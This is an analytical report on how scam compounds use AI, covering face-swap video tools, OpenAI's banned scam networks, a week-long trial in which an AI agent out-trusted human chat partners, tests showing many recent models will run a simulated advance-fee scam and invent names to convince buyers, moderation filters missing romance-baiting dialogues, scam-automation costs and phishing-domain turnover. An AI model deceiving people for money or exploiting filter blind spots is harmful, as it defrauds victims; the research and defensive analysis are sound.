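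A reporter for 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* tried Haotian AI, a popular face-swapping program that its sellers market to scammers. On a live Microsoft Teams call, he saw his own face, including his stubble and the bags under his eyes, on the body of another person, who was using a gaming laptop. TRM Labs reports that a competitor, NiMingZhe, charges about $500 for a face model for a single operator and about $3,000 for a year's package. That is more than a copied trading platform reportedly costs, but very little compared with a large romance-baiting loss.

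Someone still has to sit in front of the camera for video calls. WIRED's *Models Are Applying to Be the Face of AI Scams* (2026) describes dozens of Telegram channels that advertise for these people, who risk being held captive in a compound themselves. A summary of the investigation, LLMBase's *AI Face Models Target European Victims in Southeast Asian Scam Operations* (2026), reports that they handle up to 100 calls a day. At 100 calls, a ten-hour shift without breaks would leave six minutes per call, which fits the short "verification" calls that insiders describe.

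A convincing call could raise both the share of victims who pay and the amount they pay. None of these sources compares victims who had a call with those who did not, so the size of the effect is unknown. Using a stand-in, the older method, also worked, and fraudsters may benefit mainly from needing fewer people with a suitable face.

### What OpenAI saw in the accounts it banned

OpenAI can read what scam workers typed into its models, so its investigators don't have to rely on workers' memories as interviewers do. But they cannot see most of the messages the scammers then sent, or whether anyone paid.

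OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes scam networks that the company had banned over three months and traced to Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Several posed as investment firms and steered people to fake trading platforms. Most of their requests were for simple tasks like translation. One Cambodian network also had ChatGPT invent detailed biographies for its "investment experts". Its workers often pasted in messages that seemed to come from targets and asked for a reply in the expert's voice.

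Another Cambodian network sent bulk text messages to American phones and invited the recipients into WhatsApp groups. There, half a dozen members discussed investments, one posing as an expert and the rest as investors with varying experience and confidence. The scammers had written every part in Chinese and translated the whole conversation at once. When WhatsApp banned the groups, they generated messages blaming the bans on false reports by a competitor. A Nigerian network sought advice on reaching wealthy Latin Americans through social media advertisements. OpenAI gives no victim numbers or losses for any of these networks.

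The fake dating agency in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) used more automation. Its operators, very likely in Cambodia, bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted. It then sent him to Telegram, where he received a mix of automated replies and messages from human workers using ChatGPT. Eventually a "mentor" took over and pressed him to pay for a series of "missions" by bank transfer or digital payment wallet. The operation moved targets from junior to senior staff, as romance-baiting does, but given these payment methods it was not mainly a cryptocurrency fraud.

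OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Judging by the scammers' own messages, they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. If they took $3,000 a day from 300 victims a month, the average victim lost $300. In one letter they demanded more, telling a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at the exchange rate of the time it was about $1,200.

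The same publication describes a second Cambodian network that targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its members posed as lawyers from at least six invented firms and as the FBI's complaint centre, promised to recover the stolen funds, and asked for fees in cryptocurrency. They most often used ChatGPT to translate private messages, sometimes asking for American English or a lawyer's style, but they also made fake bar association cards with OpenAI's models. Their messages suggested that some victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm this either.

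In July 2026 OpenAI published a third set of findings, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, about a network probably based in or near Poipet, a Cambodian border city. WhatsApp supplied the first lead. According to OpenAI, the network's members ran investment, romance and gambling scams at the same time, and also posed as police officers to collect invented fines. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, and to make images of passports, legal notices and a cryptocurrency trading screen. A scammer using a dating persona might win someone's trust and then recommend cryptocurrency or gold. The scammers' messages point to hundreds of targets and to individual losses of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses and does not know the total.

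Every estimate of harm in these cases depends heavily on what scammers wrote about themselves, and workers who face punishment for missing a quota have a reason to exaggerate their results. The record of what they asked ChatGPT to do is much more reliable, because the requests are direct evidence of how they used it.

### Debts, dormitories and job advertisements

Fraud companies also use ChatGPT for ordinary office paperwork. The Myanmar centre in OpenAI's October 2025 cases used it to draw up schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage accounts. Some of the centre's workers asked it what sentence a person could get for online fraud. At the fake dating agency, ChatGPT produced daily reports that listed each target, the workers assigned to him, and a "kill" value, which was the scammers' estimate of how much they could take from him at the end. In isolated cases, users at the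 agency gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

Records from users in Poipet suggested forced labour. The users tracked employees' debts, fines, loan repayments and deductions from pay. They translated discussions of expired visas, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and attempts to escape. They also made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in the city that promised flights, meals, accommodation and work permits. OpenAI does not claim to know the circumstances of any particular worker, and a debt record alone would not prove coercion. Together, however, the records match survivors' accounts of an attractive job offer followed by a debt that the worker cannot pay off.

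AI can also help managers supervise workers more closely. CloudSeven takes random screenshots of workers' desktops and produces AI-written reports on their behaviour, and SCRM Champion offers a feature for tracking changes in a target's mood. Di Girolamo thinks managers could use this to judge how well a worker is manipulating someone, but he did not see them do so. He also could not establish which AI models, if any, CloudSeven's monitoring component uses.

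Translation between colleagues may be the office use of AI that most affects the scale of fraud. At the dating agency, Chinese-speaking supervisors used ChatGPT to communicate with Indonesian-speaking workers. Di Girolamo points out that a gang that once needed English speakers to defraud Americans can now use almost anyone who can type. This widens the pool of people whom traffickers can profitably deceive, so AI might increase the number of forced workers before it replaces any.

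### Faster work or a different kind of operation

OpenAI's investigators conclude that scammers fit AI into methods they already have. Speaking to reporters in October 2025, Ben Nimmo, the company's principal investigator, called it "new tools to do the same old job", and his colleague Michael Flossman said every case they had disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" (quoted in the news report *‘Evolution, not revolution’*). Their judgement covered more than 40 networks since early 2024, including hackers and propagandists as well as scammers.

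Much of the evidence from inside the compounds supports them. Okindo's bosses gave him a script and a quota and set a punishment for missing it, all practices that predate ChatGPT. Junior staff also still hand over to senior staff. OpenAI judged that targeted advertisements did much to attract men even at the dating agency, the most automated of the scam operations described here.

Whether AI gives scammers a new capability depends on whether one means the worker or the syndicate. A worker who speaks no English can now court someone in Ohio in fluent English for a month, which was impossible before. The syndicate could already do this with an English speaker, and AI makes it cheaper. But efficiency gains are enough to make a fraud grow. A syndicate that can reach more countries with staff from anywhere can take far more money using the same methods, so OpenAI's finding does not show that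 AI has had little effect on the scale of fraud.

Flossman also said that the models refused when requests became clearly malicious. Romance-baiting requests may rarely be clearly malicious, because a request to translate an affectionate message looks the same whether it comes from a scammer or a husband. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and looks for patterns across an account instead of judging single requests.

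TRM Labs stated in August 2026 that victim conversations "have moved from scripted human operators to AI chat" that adapts to the victim's language and keeps a profile of the victim over weeks. If this were true of most operations, it would be a much bigger change than OpenAI describes.

TRM Labs gives no figure, case or source for that claim. Its wider index of criminal AI use combines its own blockchain data with a review of published evidence, and relies on its experts' judgement where it cannot measure AI use directly. Nobody can tell from a payment who typed a message. TRM's closest measurement is the share of scam reports that involve AI, which has grown about thirteenfold since 2022. ChatGPT was available for only a month of that year, and the share includes deepfakes and fake AI trading bots as well as chatbots. TRM is probably right that some victims never notice AI and so leave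 it out of their reports, but we still can't tell from this how many conversations AI has taken over from people.

TRM's claim is also hard to reconcile with its own outlook, which treats the replacement of trafficked workers by AI as a future development and describes compounds as still dependent on a large trafficked workforce. Ari Redbord, the company's head of global policy, told the Associated Press in 2026 that the world was "moving towards" a time when scams might not need human scammers. The claim and the outlook are consistent if "AI chat" means that a model drafts the words and a worker pastes them in. In that case, TRM and OpenAI are describing the same practice, and TRM's wording makes it sound more automated than it is.

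A more direct clue comes from the Poipet network, whose managers advertised for "chatters" and kept accounts of what their workers owed. They would have had little reason to do this if software had taken over the chatting. But both OpenAI's cases and the interviews over-represent operations that use human workers. A gang that ran a freely downloadable model on its own servers would not appear in OpenAI's records, and if it had no workers, there would be no survivors to interview.

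Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that such gangs were not yet common in 2025 because trafficked labour still cost less than paying for a model by the message. A worker can paste text into a free ChatGPT account, but a fully automated system needs paid access and someone to build it. The researchers expected this barrier to weaken as prices fell, and they had already seen greetings and the first days of trust-building become more automated over the previous year.

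## Whether an AI agent can replace the human scammer

None of the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed had seen a model court a victim from start to finish. The researchers therefore built an AI agent, a program in which a model carries out a long task by itself, and tested it against people at building trust. The agent did better, but the people were not real scammers. A gang that wanted to replace its workers would also need to know what an agent costs and whether it can get a reluctant person to pay.

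### The seven-day trial

Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from the first author's university and its wider networks. Thirty-two people started the main trial and 22 finished it, 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries. They thought they were helping with research on how people form relationships online. Each of them chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. One partner was a person and the other was the agent, which ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Nobody told them that either partner was a machine.

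Both partners followed a week-long agenda based on scam playbooks and victims' chats, though the researchers kept the conversations platonic. The agent moved from hobbies and food to more personal subjects, and on the fourth day it pretended to be ill to win sympathy. On the last day each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, in place of the trading platform a scammer would recommend.

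Before learning the truth, participants answered questions about how much they trusted each partner. They trusted the agent more on an overall score that combined several standard trust scales (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand. The evidence for the agent's lead was strongest on emotional trust, or whether the participant could confide in the partner (p = 0.004), and weaker on reliability, or whether the partner would keep a promise (p = 0.076). Someone about to send money to a partner's trading platform also needs to believe the partner is reliable, so the trial is weaker evidence about that step than the overall score suggests.

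The agent also persuaded more people to install an app. Of the 22 participants, 46% (about 10 people) installed the app the agent recommended, and 18% (about 4) installed the one the human partner recommended.

Participants described the agent as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". They sent it 70% to 80% of their messages and the rest to the human partner. The agent kept up its human persona all week. A few participants had doubts, but nearly all of them came to believe they were talking to a person, even after mistakes such as forgetting a participant's name.

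### Ten people against four

The evidence on trust is stronger than the evidence on compliance. Every participant rated both partners, so differences in how trusting participants were by nature do not affect the comparison. Gressel and colleagues also call the gap in compliance significant, but they give no p-value for it. With so few people, its significance depends on how many complied with both partners, which they do not report. If all four people who complied with the human partner also complied with the agent, such a gap would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If one of those four refused the agent, the figure rises to 7%, and if all four did, to 18%.

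The two requests also differed. The agent recommended a productivity app that it claimed to have helped improve, work it had mentioned two days earlier. The human partner recommended a puzzle game on a different pretext. Some participants may have preferred a productivity app or wanted to do a friend a favour.

Participants who trusted the university had little reason to refuse either request. The apps were free and came from an official app store, and the partners had introduced themselves as members of the study team. The 46% therefore can't be used to estimate how many people would send an agent money.

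Participants in the trial had agreed to chat every day, so it could not test whether an agent can hold a stranger's interest after a "wrong number" text, when most targets drop out. Ten of the 32 people who started left anyway, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. Those who stayed were probably more willing than most people to chat with strangers. But they were also well educated and probably more used to technology than a typical victim, and the agent still deceived them.

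It is hard to say whether the human partners were better or worse than real scammers. They had six hours of training rather than months of practice, and no supervisor threatening them with violence, but they also did not have to keep up a hundred other conversations. Scam workers now usually draft their messages with ChatGPT, so it would have been fairer to compare the agent with a person who did the same.

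Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, as people reinterpreted oddities that they had explained away during the week. That seems right, and participants also had an easier task than a victim does, because they knew that exactly one of their two partners was an AI and could compare them. Even so, the result suggests that the agent left clues that people can notice when told to look.

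### Newer models in simulated scams

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are now old models. Newer ones should be better at keeping a story consistent for a week, but they may also be more likely to refuse to take part in a scam.

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested whether ten recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, would carry out a scam. Each played a seller who offers free patio furniture online, asks for all or half of a $70 delivery fee in advance, and never delivers. The same model played the buyer, in four versions that ranged from credulous to guarded. In 737 of 1,200 conversations, or 61%, the buyer paid in advance, usually by the third turn.

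Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations, and Meta's Muse Spark often broke off to warn the buyer. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused, but in 88 of its 120 conversations it agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, which defeats the scam. The guarded buyers, who wanted proof that the seller was a real person, paid in 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. Some sellers convinced them by making up a name or phone number.

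Squire does not treat these as success rates against people. The simulated buyers wanted the furniture and had been told they were in a simulation. The experiment does show that many current models will ask a stranger for money under false pretences, even when they identify a possible scam in their own reasoning or messages. The buyer still paid in 133 such conversations.

Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, tested AI agents on a romance scam in an artificial environment with a dating site, a social network and webmail. To succeed, an agent had to email the target a request for a bank transfer. Nineteen models made ten attempts each, and 21 of the 190 attempts (11%) succeeded, according to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026). All 21 came from open models, which anyone can download and run. The smallest models could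 not do the task, and the leading commercial models generally stopped before the end.

The simulated targets in this experiment always cooperated, so it measured whether an agent could complete the steps, not whether it could persuade anyone. The 11% success rate covers all 19 models, whereas a gang would use only the one that worked best.

The two experiments' results for commercial models seem to conflict. GPT-6.1 Sol Pro got the buyer to pay in 75% of Squire's conversations, while no commercial model reached the payment request in *Cheap Date?*. The most likely reason is that selling furniture looks like ordinary business and a romance that ends in a request for money does not. If so, the safeguards offer the least protection during the weeks of friendly talk before anyone mentions money.

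### Why filters miss a friendly scam

AI companies offer developers filters that check messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three of them on 250 romance-baiting dialogues. They used GPT-4.1 to write the dialogues from themes in a scam playbook, because they could not ethically send victims' real messages to outside companies. Three specialists reviewed 40% of the dialogues for realism. Each dialogue covered seven days of contact and trust-building, with 30 to 50 turns a day. The table shows how often each filter flagged at least one message in a dialogue.

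| Type of conversation (250 each) | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

None of the three filters detected a romance-baiting dialogue for the right reason. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, but the researchers read the flagged messages and found that it had flagged the wrong thing every time. In one case it classified affectionate teasing as harassment. The length of the dialogues could explain the number of flags. Each had about 280 turns, so a filter that wrongly flags one message in 1,300 would flag 19% of the dialogues.

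This result is weaker evidence against AI safeguards than it seems. The OpenAI and Google filters look mainly for abuse and toxic language, and they also missed every tax scam. Only Llama Guard was any good at detecting fraud, so its 2% detection rate for romance-baiting is the informative result. It caught the tax scams because they contain threats and urgent demands. A romance-baiting message can simply ask whether someone has eaten lunch, which no filter could sensibly block.

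To catch the scam, a system would have to keep weeks of messages and look for a sequence, such as quick intimacy, questions about work and savings, hints of wealth, and then a tip about cryptocurrency. Before the tip, there may be little to separate the scam from a real romance. Real romances are also far more common, which makes false alarms a serious problem. If one in 1,000 affectionate conversations is a scam, and a detector catches 90% of the scams but wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations, it would flag about 11 genuine conversations for every scam it catches.

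Few companies can see a whole scam. Scammers move victims to encrypted messaging apps early, and senior staff take over when the conversation turns to investment. The company whose model wrote the affectionate messages may never see the request for money. OpenAI's account-wide checks can't help when a gang runs an open model on its own server.

### What a month of conversation costs

Gressel and colleagues published no figures to support the insiders' claim that trafficked labour was cheaper than a model. Newer studies allow a rough cost comparison, though it rests on several assumptions.

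Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the trafficked worker who posed as Ella, chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift, as Kinetz (2026) reported in *Four days to make victims fall in love*. If an agent had to match this 30 days a month and send each person 20 messages a day, half of the roughly 40 daily turns in the synthetic dialogues, it would send 60,000 messages a month. Few workers could keep this up, since it means one message every 27 seconds for 15 hours a day, so this figure overstates what an agent would have to do to replace one.

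The price per message comes from Squire. Her four cheapest models cost less than half a cent for each payment they obtained, or at most 0.17 cents a message at about three messages per payment. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 13 cents per payment and obtained 25 payments in 120 conversations. If those conversations also averaged three messages, each message cost about 0.9 cents. A romance needs more computing than a furniture sale because the model has to reread its persona and notes on earlier days before each reply, so the last column of the table assumes that every message costs ten times as much.

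| Model | Cost per message in Squire's test | 60,000 messages | 60,000 messages at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cheapest models | Up to $0.0017 | Up to $100 | Up to $1,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About $0.009 | About $540 | About $5,400 |

A worker costs less than the cheapest models only if the gang spends under $100 to $1,000 a month on that worker, including food, housing and guards.

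*Cheap Date?* gives an indirect price for human labour. Successful attempts with open models cost about $0.20 each, according to EconoTimes, and the researchers estimate that such models cut the cost of a scam by more than 90%. A scam run by a person must therefore cost at least $2. Koorimannil had four days to make each target fall in love, so a worker with 100 targets at a time would handle 750 a month, which would cost $1,500 at $2 each. By this measure, the cheapest models cost less than the worker even if their cost is multiplied by ten, while Opus costs less only at the lower price.

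The $1,500 is the least certain figure here because it extrapolates from the price of a short simulated scam to a month of real work. A captive may cost the gang much less, and can even bring in a ransom. One insider's family paid $40,000 to get the insider out of Myanmar. A syndicate that already has the building, the guards and the captives saves little by replacing a captive with a model. The insiders may have been right about their own compounds in 2025, even if a new gang would find models cheaper today.

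The $0.20 estimate leaves out an automated gang's other operating costs, such as a programmer and a steady supply of phone numbers and social media accounts to replace those that platforms ban.

Cheaper labour alone adds little to profit, so the larger effect could come from pursuing targets whom workers now drop. Workers screen out people who have little money, answer rarely or keep expressing doubts, because they are not worth weeks of attention. With the cheapest models, sending 20 messages a day for eight weeks would cost between $2 and $19. At that price, a target who might lose only $500 is worth pursuing even if the chance of success is 4%. Automation could therefore lead to many more victims among poorer people, whom the compounds now ignore.

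### Why managers keep the last stage

Of the 145 insiders, 127 described a systematic handover to senior staff before the money moved. Gressel and colleagues expect these handovers to continue even if software takes over the earlier stages. The person who closes the deal has to both improvise when the victim resists and coordinate the false balance, the invented fees and the laundering.

Managers are cautious because the sums are large. A.H., the woman in the Ohio case, lost $663,352. If an AI agent had extracted 1% less, the gang would have lost more than $6,600, which could pay for months of chatting by a model or a person. Few victims reach this stage, so it needs few staff, and replacing them would save little while putting the most money at risk.

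Secrecy may be another reason. One worker said she did not know how the company took the money, because another team took over the account once the relationship was stable. Workers who never handle payments have less chance to steal them and know less that they could tell the police.

Squire's results give managers some reason to be cautious. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 gave up on advance payment in 85 of their 90 conversations with the guarded buyer, which a fraudster would consider a ruinous mistake. Other models held out for it or lied, so a gang could avoid this weakness by choosing one of those. No experiment has yet tested the harder task of getting real people to keep paying fees once they start to suspect fraud, and for ethical reasons none is likely to.

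### Automated scams found in 2026

The closest real case to full automation is a network of fake dating apps that Anthropic banned from using its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists it among the most notable cases of the preceding months, which it says are not typical. The Chinese news article *杀猪盘用上了AI，骗局开始批量生产* (高, 2026) reports that a studio in China ran more than 20 apps and told users that everyone on them was real. Many of the matches were personas run by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* gives the same totals.

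If each user chatted for four days and each worker handled 100 users at a time, the studio would have needed about 70 human workers to do this, all busy every day. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because the totals do not show how long users kept chatting.

The studio did not have to persuade anyone to invest, which is the stage that romance-baiting gangs find hardest to automate. Its users bought tokens to keep matching and chatting, so the conversation itself brought in the money. The case shows that models can handle deceptive romantic chat on a commercial scale, but not that they can persuade someone to invest their pension. The studio still paid part-time workers to appear on video calls and do other things the models could not.

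*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found similar limits, with automated romance fraud still needing a lot of human review and input. Forum members may know little about the large compounds, so their experience is a limited guide to what a syndicate with its own software team can do. Some members argued that AI-written affection had flooded the market and made contact with a real person more valuable. If they are right, cheap models will write more of the messages, but gangs will still need people who can appear on camera.

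## Replacing blocked domains and servers

Whether a person or AI writes them, a gang's messages usually lead to a website that browsers can block and a hosting company can shut down. Gangs respond by putting up another copy. The largest operations do this thousands of times a week, mostly by using template kits and buying web addresses in bulk rather than by using AI.

### From registration to replacement

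To put a site online, a fraudster buys a domain (the name in a web address) from a registrar and rents space on a server from a hosting company. The domain's records direct visitors to the server's numerical IP address. Because the domain and server are obtained separately, a fraudster who loses one can keep using the other, by pointing a new domain at the same server or the old domain at a new server.

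Defenders often find new scam sites through the certificates that browsers expect every site to have, because public logs record each one as it is issued. *The Poorest Man in Babylon* (Muzammil, Pitumpe et al., 2025) describes Crimson, a system that reads about 25 million domain names a day from these logs. It keeps names containing words typical of cryptocurrency investment sites, waits 12 hours for each site to go live, takes a screenshot and uses a language model to classify the text. Crimson identified 43,572 scam sites in the first eight months of 2024.

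A defender who finds a scam site can ask the registrar or host to take it down, or report it to a blocklist so that browsers or wallets warn visitors. A blocklisted site keeps running, and people whose software doesn't use that blocklist can still reach it.

Fraudsters delay discovery by screening visitors. Netcraft's *Inside the Lighthouse and Lucid PhaaS Campaigns Targeting 316 Global Brands* describes how the Lucid phishing kit checks the visitor's country, the device and the exact page requested. Anyone who fails the check sees a fake shop selling shoes or women's clothing. Liang (2025) reports in *Recent Cryptocurrency Investment Scam Campaigns* that some investment scams also redirect people through hacked legitimate sites, whose good reputation protects the link. Victims end up at a fake news article promoting the investment, while scanners are shown a harmless placeholder.

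Gangs also monitor blocklists. *The Smishing Deluge*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes specialists called "blocklist scanners", who check a gang's domains against blocklists and prompt it to replace those that are listed. Other specialists sell disposable domains.

### Lighthouse

The best-documented example of this trade is Lighthouse, the Chinese-language phishing kit behind many of the fake toll and parcel texts that Americans received in 2025. Its developer belongs to what researchers call the Smishing Triad, a loose network of Chinese-speaking criminals who sell and use such kits.

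The Lighthouse phishing kit offers more than 600 templates imitating over 400 companies and agencies, according to Google's legal complaint, summarised by Krebs on Security (2025). Netcraft found prices from $88 a week to $1,588 a year. Customers need little skill to use the kit, which Google called "phishing for dummies" (quoted in Schneier on Security's *Scam USPS and E-Z Pass Texts and Websites*, 2025). Google also said customers could choose a version for text-message scams or one for fake shops. The developer advertises one-click setup and updates and "300+ front desk staff worldwide", according to Silent Push's *Smishing Triad*.

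Most of these sites steal payment cards. A visitor enters card details to pay a small toll or delivery fee, and the thieves try to add the card to Apple's or Google's mobile wallet on a phone they control. The bank then sends the cardholder a one-time code, and the fake page asks for it. Krebs on Security notes that these codes expire within minutes, so someone has to be at the phones to use them. Adding websites therefore brings in more money only if the gang has enough people to process the cards.

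Lighthouse's victims mostly lose money from bank cards, which matters when anyone counts it as cryptocurrency fraud. The kit featured in Koven's Senate testimony because its customers pay for it in cryptocurrency. Unit 42 found imitations of cryptocurrency exchanges and wallets in the wider Smishing Triad campaign, but imitations of toll services and the US Postal Service accounted for about 118,000 of the campaign's 194,345 web hostnames, or 61%.

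Google sued 25 unnamed defendants in New York on 12 November 2025 under racketeering, trademark and computer fraud laws. Google's *A dual strategy* puts the harm at over a million victims and between 12.7 million and 115 million stolen US cards, a range too wide to show much more than that many cards were stolen. *Google Gets Injunction in SDNY RICO Suit Against Phishing Scammers Using Lighthouse* (Lee, 2025) reports that the court granted an injunction later that month. Ford Merrill, a security researcher who tracks these groups, told Krebs on Security that a judgment could help Google press the Chinese hosting companies Tencent and Alibaba to remove sites. He expected the people behind Lighthouse to disappear for a while and return, perhaps under another name.

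### How many sites are live at once

A simple relation links the number of fraudulent sites to how quickly gangs create and lose them:

**average number of live sites = new sites per day × average lifetime in days**

It holds when both quantities are fairly steady. Koven testified that criminals used Lighthouse to create about 200,000 sites in 20 days, or 10,000 a day, but did not say how long the sites lasted. Unit 42 found that 29% of the Smishing Triad's domains stayed active for two days or less and 71% for less than a week, while just under 6% stayed active for more than three months. It published no average, so the table uses an assumed average of ten days. This is longer than most of the domains lasted because the few that survive for months raise the average.

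| Scenario | New sites per day | Average lifetime (assumed) | Live sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koven's figure for Lighthouse | 10,000 | 10 days | 100,000 |
| Lifetime halves | 10,000 | 5 days | 50,000 |
| Site creation doubles | 20,000 | 10 days | 200,000 |
| Both happen | 20,000 | 5 days | 100,000 |

If defenders remove sites twice as fast, half as many are online at any time, but the gang can restore the number by creating sites twice as fast. It then has to buy twice as many domains, and how much this cuts its profit depends on what each domain costs and earns.

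A scam site can stop being useful to a thief before it is taken down. If most visitors' browsers block it after two days, the thief gains little from another eight days online.

The figure of 200,000 sites in 20 days is doubtful. TechRepublic's *Google Sues China-Based ‘Lighthouse’ Phishing Service After $1B+ Scams Target Millions* attributes it to data from the security company Silent Push. But Silent Push reported in spring 2025 that it saw about 25,000 Smishing Triad domains in any eight-day period, and just over 90,000 during the whole campaign. At 10,000 a day, Lighthouse alone would have added 80,000 in eight days. The 20-day figure in Silent Push's report is for page visits, which exceeded a million.

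The same relation gives a rough alternative estimate. The domains seen over eight days are those already live at the start plus those added since. If the average lifetime is again ten days, 25,000 domains imply about 1,400 new ones a day and 14,000 live at any moment. Unit 42 counted nearly 30,000 new domains in March 2025, its busiest month, or about 1,000 a day. Both daily rates are far below 10,000.

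Silent Push may have given Google newer data, or the larger number may count separate web addresses on the same domain. Counting addresses can make the number much larger, since Google's figures for the Outsider kit average over 170 addresses per site.

### How long cryptocurrency scam sites last

Measured lifetimes vary widely. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), a study of scam texts reported by phone users, found that their domains had a median lifetime of 118 days. For delivery scams, a Lighthouse speciality, the median was 113 days, compared with under a week for the domains Unit 42 tracked. The study partly attributes the long lifetimes to scammers re-registering lapsed domains. It also cites earlier research that found an average lifetime of 12 days but a median of about half an hour. When lifetimes are this skewed, a few long-lived sites can make up most of those online, so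 using the median in the churn relation would greatly underestimate the number of sites online.

Blocklists can catch ordinary phishing sites fairly quickly. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) measured the delay between a domain's registration and its appearance on a blocklist. The shortest median delays were 1.3 days for sites imitating the Russian online shop Ozon and 1.4 days for sites imitating the US Postal Service. That is still long enough for the Smishing Triad to finish using many of its shortest-lived domains.

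Cryptocurrency scam sites last much longer than ordinary phishing sites. *Unveiling the Risks of NFT Promotion Scams* (2023) compared ordinary phishing sites with ones that targeted owners of NFTs, tokens that represent digital items such as artwork. Within three weeks, 81% of the ordinary sites had gone offline, with a median removal time of nine hours. Only 13.8% of the NFT sites had gone offline, with a median removal time of 149 hours, and some of these may have closed because the thieves already had the money.

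The best data on fake investment sites come from Crimson. Muzammil and colleagues checked each site daily and found that 22,983 were still running the scam at the end of the eight months. The paper reports this as 47%, but it is 53% of the 43,572 sites. Crimson found 189 new sites a day, so the churn relation gives an average lifetime of about 122 days after detection. The true average must be longer, because the sites still running had not reached their full lifetimes.

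Errors in Crimson's classification could change this result. Its language models were right about 88% of the time in a test on 300 sites, half of them scams. About 320,000 domains reached the models over the eight months. If the models misclassified 5% of the legitimate ones, roughly 14,000 of the 43,572 sites would not be scams. Legitimate sites tend to stay online, so in the worst case the minimum average time online for the real scams would fall to about 70 days. That is still much longer than most of the Smishing Triad's domains lasted.

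Few of these sites ever reached a blocklist, so it is impossible to give a typical delay before listing. Muzammil and colleagues looked up a random third of them. VirusTotal, which combines the results of many security scanners, flagged 20%. The blocklist used by MetaMask, a popular cryptocurrency wallet, contained 2%, and Google Safe Browsing, which protects users of the main web browsers, contained 1%. Even if 14,000 of the sites were legitimate, MetaMask's blocklist would cover only about 3% of the rest.

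A romance-baiting victim may check a fake balance for months, so the fraudster benefits from keeping the site online that long. If it disappears during that time, the fraudster has to explain why. A toll scam page only needs to last the minutes it takes a visitor to enter a card number. Each takedown could therefore do more damage to romance baiting than to card theft, but only if it happens before the victim has paid.

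### Several scams on one server

Putting many scams on one server saves money but makes them easier to link to one another. DomainTools' *Inside a Crypto Scam Nexus* (2025) describes an Alibaba Cloud server that hosted at least three cryptocurrency schemes between April and August 2025. One site, MedAI Genesis, advertised a health token and contained an unfinished imitation of a wallet prompt, apparently for a future drainer. Another offered a trading app called Novacrypt. On an iPhone, installing it only added an icon that opened a phishing page in the browser. The third was a fake trading platform whose code tried to contact an address also used by Android malware.

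DomainTools counted at least eight domains on the server, but its list includes subdomains and has only six separately registered names. Most came from one registrar, Gname. The clearest link between the scams was a Novacrypt address that someone had mistakenly set up to display a different scam, a supposed AI company called EWN AI. By late September, Novacrypt's main domain no longer pointed to the server. DomainTools could not tell whether the gang had moved it or a company had taken it down. It reports no victims or losses.

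DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a larger cryptocurrency scam operation, with about 250 domains. In Crimson's data, 10% of the IP addresses hosted more than half of the scam sites, and one hosting company, Hostinger, had about a quarter of them. Muzammil and colleagues see this concentration as an opportunity for takedowns. They also found that 2,355 sites went offline and came back at a different host, which suggests that the first host had removed them.

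Sharing an IP address is weak evidence of a common owner, because cheap hosting companies put unrelated customers on the same server. Shared contact details are better evidence. One phone number appeared on 121 of the sites and one email address on 184, sometimes in leftover code that visitors never see. But these details may identify the seller of a template rather than the gang using it.

### What AI adds to the turnover

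Few uses of AI in this part of the business have been documented. Apart from pages made with AI site builders, the main example is the alleged use of Gemini by Outsider's customers. Google counted 9,000 Outsider sites in five months, which is about 60 a day even if AI wrote all of them. By the lower estimates, the Smishing Triad was adding at least 1,000 domains a day in spring 2025. Unit 42 and Netcraft describe that trade in detail without mentioning generative AI.

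Gangs may also use AI to write the scripts that register domains and set up servers. This would be unsurprising because models are good at this kind of programming, but it is an inference. Lighthouse customers would gain little because they already have one-click setup.

Template kits explain most of the observed volume in cryptocurrency fraud too. Liang reports two investment scam campaigns, with 5,390 and 7,528 domains, each identified by a stock page title that its sites shared. Unit 42 found thousands of fake cryptocurrency platforms whose uniform design suggests a standard toolkit. In Crimson's data, 40% of the sites had a home page that closely resembled at least one other site's. Muzammil and colleagues found links for 88%, but that figure is weaker evidence of copying because it also counts shared servers and common software.

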